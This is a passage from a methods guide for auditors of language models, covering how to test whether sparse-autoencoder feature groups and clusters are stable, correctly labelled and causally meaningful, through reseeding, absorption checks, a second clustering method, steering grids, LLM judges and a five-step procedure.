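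The same check applies to SAE features, because people usually name them from the texts that activate them most. An auditor who names a group of features from news stories should also look at the group's strongest activations on code and chat. If the pattern changes, the auditor should either add the kind of text to the name or split the group.

### Another training run

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other so that the average cosine between partners was as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder's directions and the decoder's, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times,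 with a cosine of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features, and two trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 each, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its closest partner in another SAE responded to groups of characters inside words. An auditor grouping legal features could therefore get a different group from each SAE.

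A later study is more reassuring about the features that matter most for reconstruction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The researchers matched features using only the decoder, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 42%. Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

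That result describes averages over ordinary text, but audits often look for something rare. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A feature for an unusual failure could easily appear in one run but not the next.

Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that unstable features are often different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose one SAE finds three features with the directions

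(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1)

and another finds

(−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (⅔, ⅔, −⅓).

The highest cosine similarity between a feature in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7. Yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so an auditor who compared features one by one would miss that the group as a whole had reappeared.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable features of one run lay in much the same space as those of another. But that space was large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so a small group, such as one for legal citations, would need its own comparison between runs.

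The type of SAE also matters. At a similar number of active features, an older type that uses the penalty described at the start had more repeatable features (81% were stable and 0.3% unstable), but it explained 83% of the variance in the model's activity instead of 89%. The researchers could avoid this loss by pooling features from several runs, starting a new SAE from those that reappeared most often, and training it briefly.

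An SAE can reconstruct its inputs well before its features have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features strictly matched the reference. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two such SAEs will learn the same features, given enough data, if training finds the best solution and only one set of features is best. If the two sets of three directions above fitted the data equally well, the second condition would fail, and no amount of data would make the SAEs' features match.

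### Gaps from feature absorption

A stable, correctly labelled feature can still fail to activate on some inputs that fit its label. Paulo and Belrose describe this problem, called feature absorption, in an SAE with a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The general feature may not activate on "lion", although the word starts with L.

The training penalty encourages it. Suppose the directions for "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular and have length 1. To represent the word "lion", an SAE can activate both features at 1, for a penalty of 2λ. Or it can make the "lion" feature's direction the sum of the two and leave the "starts with L" feature off. The combined direction has length √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ, and the reconstruction is identical.

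For an auditor, the equivalent might be a general feature for refusals and a specific one for refusing medical questions. Every text that activates the general feature would be a refusal, so its label would look accurate. But the feature might not activate on medical refusals, and a group built from it would leave them out. If the auditor then turned off the group, the model might still refuse medical questions, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that it has a separate mechanism for those refusals.

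*A is for Absorption* (2024) uses first letters to measure the problem, because a word's first letter is easy to check. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise a letter using only k features. If one more feature raised the F1 score by more than a set amount, they counted the letter as split between features. L was split, because two features did much better than one, but N was not. They also found that absorption was more common in SAEs that were wider or had fewer features active at once.

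In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, allowing fewer active features made SAEs more alike across seeds, but *A is for Absorption* links it to more absorption. Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had less of it than the reference. An auditor has to look for the gaps directly, by collecting texts that have the property, without using the features to find them, and checking which ones the group misses.

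### Another method

A group is less likely to be an artifact of one method if a second method with different weaknesses also finds it. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens without an SAE. They made many small changes to the weights of Pythia-14M and recorded how the model's error on each token varied with a measurement of each part of the network. These values, called susceptibilities, should be similar for tokens that the model predicts in similar ways.

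The researchers clustered 780,000 tokens and got 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting were in different clusters, while different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign were in the same cluster.

They then looked for SAE features that matched each cluster. A feature counted as a match if, in at least 80% of the sampled passages, it was unusually active on the clustered token compared with the surrounding text. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other clusters, so they weren't simply active everywhere.

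This is moderate support for the clusters that matched. Many clusters consist of a single token in a particular role, such as an opening bracket after a function name, and two methods can easily both detect a pattern that simple. The rule also looks for a feature to match each cluster, but not for a cluster to match each feature. At most 259 of the SAEs' 98,304 features (32,768 in each of three layers) were recorded as a cluster's match, so most of what the SAEs found has no counterpart among the clusters.

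The other 251 clusters may still be right. The SAEs came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for Pythia-14M. Gordon and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the match rate, since several features can be active on one token but each token belongs to at most one cluster.

They also tested the same clusters on larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Tokens from the same cluster were still more closely linked to each other than randomly chosen tokens were, which suggests that the clusters reflect patterns in the text that larger models also respond to. But clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters, so the number of clusters is less stable than the patterns.

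### An intervention

The tests so far examine when a group is active, but testing what it does requires an intervention. Researchers often check a label by steering one feature at one strength, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) point out in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They varied the strength, and compared steering single features with steering several together and steering in random directions.

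One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model said things like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They steered it while asking the model about its own nature, and counted the answers with a disclaimer:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

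Lowering the feature removed disclaimers, as its label would suggest, but raising it removed them too. At +500, the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. An auditor who had only lowered the feature would have thought the test confirmed the label.

The evidence from Qwen is messy, because with steering at +500 only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Lowering it reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%. Most of this text was as varied as normal text. These are only two features, and a search through 50 in Qwen found no other clear case, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen don't estimate how many labels fail in this way.

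Their test of several features together matters more for groups, because it found an effect that testing the features one at a time would have missed. Lowering any one of three Qwen features did not impair ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe. Lowering all three together replaced words with invented codes in 7 of 72 answers. Random directions that disturbed the model about equally did this in 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features did it in none of 360.

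On Llama, however, steering one feature harder in the same direction did about as much damage as steering three together. An auditor therefore has to compare interventions with equal total steering strength before attributing the damage to the group.

The study also found that common checks for broken text can fail. Programs that look for repeated words reported no problems in text with only about a third of the normal variety of vocabulary. An auditor should read some steered answers before deciding that a behaviour has changed.

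### An LLM judge instead of people

Most of these tests need someone to read the groups many times, so it would help if an LLM could do the judging. In *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, Miller and Alexander (2024) call ChatGPT a reliable proxy for human reviewers. They sorted 38,639 Twitter biographies into ten clusters with each of three methods, and made ten random clusters for comparison. They had 39 people name the clusters, then had ChatGPT name them 39 times.

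Each cluster's score was the share of its names that contained the most common naming word. If 30 of 39 names contained "Trump", the score would be 0.77. People and ChatGPT ranked the methods similarly, and both named clusters from a language model's embeddings most consistently. ChatGPT also gave the random clusters less distinct names than people did, which is the better result because random clusters shouldn't differ.

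But 39 answers from one model aren't equivalent to answers from 39 people. If ChatGPT misreads a cluster the same way every time, its score goes up. It could answer "None", yet it named every cluster from the embeddings, including one that most people left unnamed. Miller and Alexander take this as a sign of human bias, but a model that finds themes too readily would do the same. ChatGPT also named one cluster after the content of its biographies and missed their common feature, which was that they were full of emojis. Different versions of ChatGPT gave different results.

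Stronger evidence against relying on a judge comes from a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on it, few features reappeared across seeds, but LLM-written descriptions could still score highly at predicting where the features were active. A random network can probably respond consistently to particular words, and a judge can describe that accurately. The score shows that a description fits a feature, and detection scores for supernodes mainly show the same kind of fit.

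A judge can be more useful when asked to tell stable features from unstable ones. GPT-5 did this with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned word fragments much more often.

To check whether a judge is good enough for a particular audit, an auditor can have the judge and two people rate the same clusters, including random ones and borderline cases. If the judge's kappa with each person is about as high as the kappa between the two people, the judge can reasonably replace a third person. The auditor should repeat the comparison whenever the judge model changes.

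### A procedure for auditors

An auditor can combine these tests as follows, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Set data aside.** Before clustering, hold back a fifth of the items and, if possible, all the texts from one source.
2. **Resample and recluster.** Draw 20 random samples, each with 80% of the remaining items, and cluster each with a new seed. Leave out some of the constraints each time too, since even correct ones can make a grouping worse. For groups of SAE features, repeat the analysis with a second SAE and compare whole groups.
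3. **Use a second annotator.** Mix in random clusters, have both people judge and name everything separately, and calculate kappa before they discuss it.
4. **Try the names on the held-back data.** Give someone the names and have them sort the held-back items, then compare the result with the algorithm's. Search separately for items that have the property but fall outside the group.
5. **Intervene.** Write down what the name predicts, then raise and lower the group at several strengths. Compare it with an equally influential group and with random directions of the same size. For a cluster of outputs, edit the inputs instead.

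In step 2, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) can stay high even when a small group is lost. Suppose 1,000 transcripts form two clusters of 490 and one of 20 failures, and the next run puts the 20 failures in one of the large clusters. The ARI between the two runs is still 0.96. The auditor should also take each original cluster, find the new cluster that overlaps with it most, and calculate their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items in both clusters divided by the number in either. For the failures, this is 20/510, or about 0.04.

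A grouping can be stable without answering the auditor's question. K-means with several starts would group the four hundred answers about medicines and passwords by topic in practically every sample, which doesn't help an auditor who wants to find the refusals. Step 4 would reveal this if the auditor had named one cluster "refusals", because half of the refusals would be in the other cluster.

How the auditor should treat a group that fails depends on which step it failed. If it passes the first four steps but fails the intervention, its name may still describe when the features are active, but the auditor shouldn't use it to explain the model's behaviour. If 20 transcripts end up in different groups when the auditor reclusters them, each may still contain a real failure. The auditor can read them to find out, and report any failures individually without claiming that they form a natural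 group.
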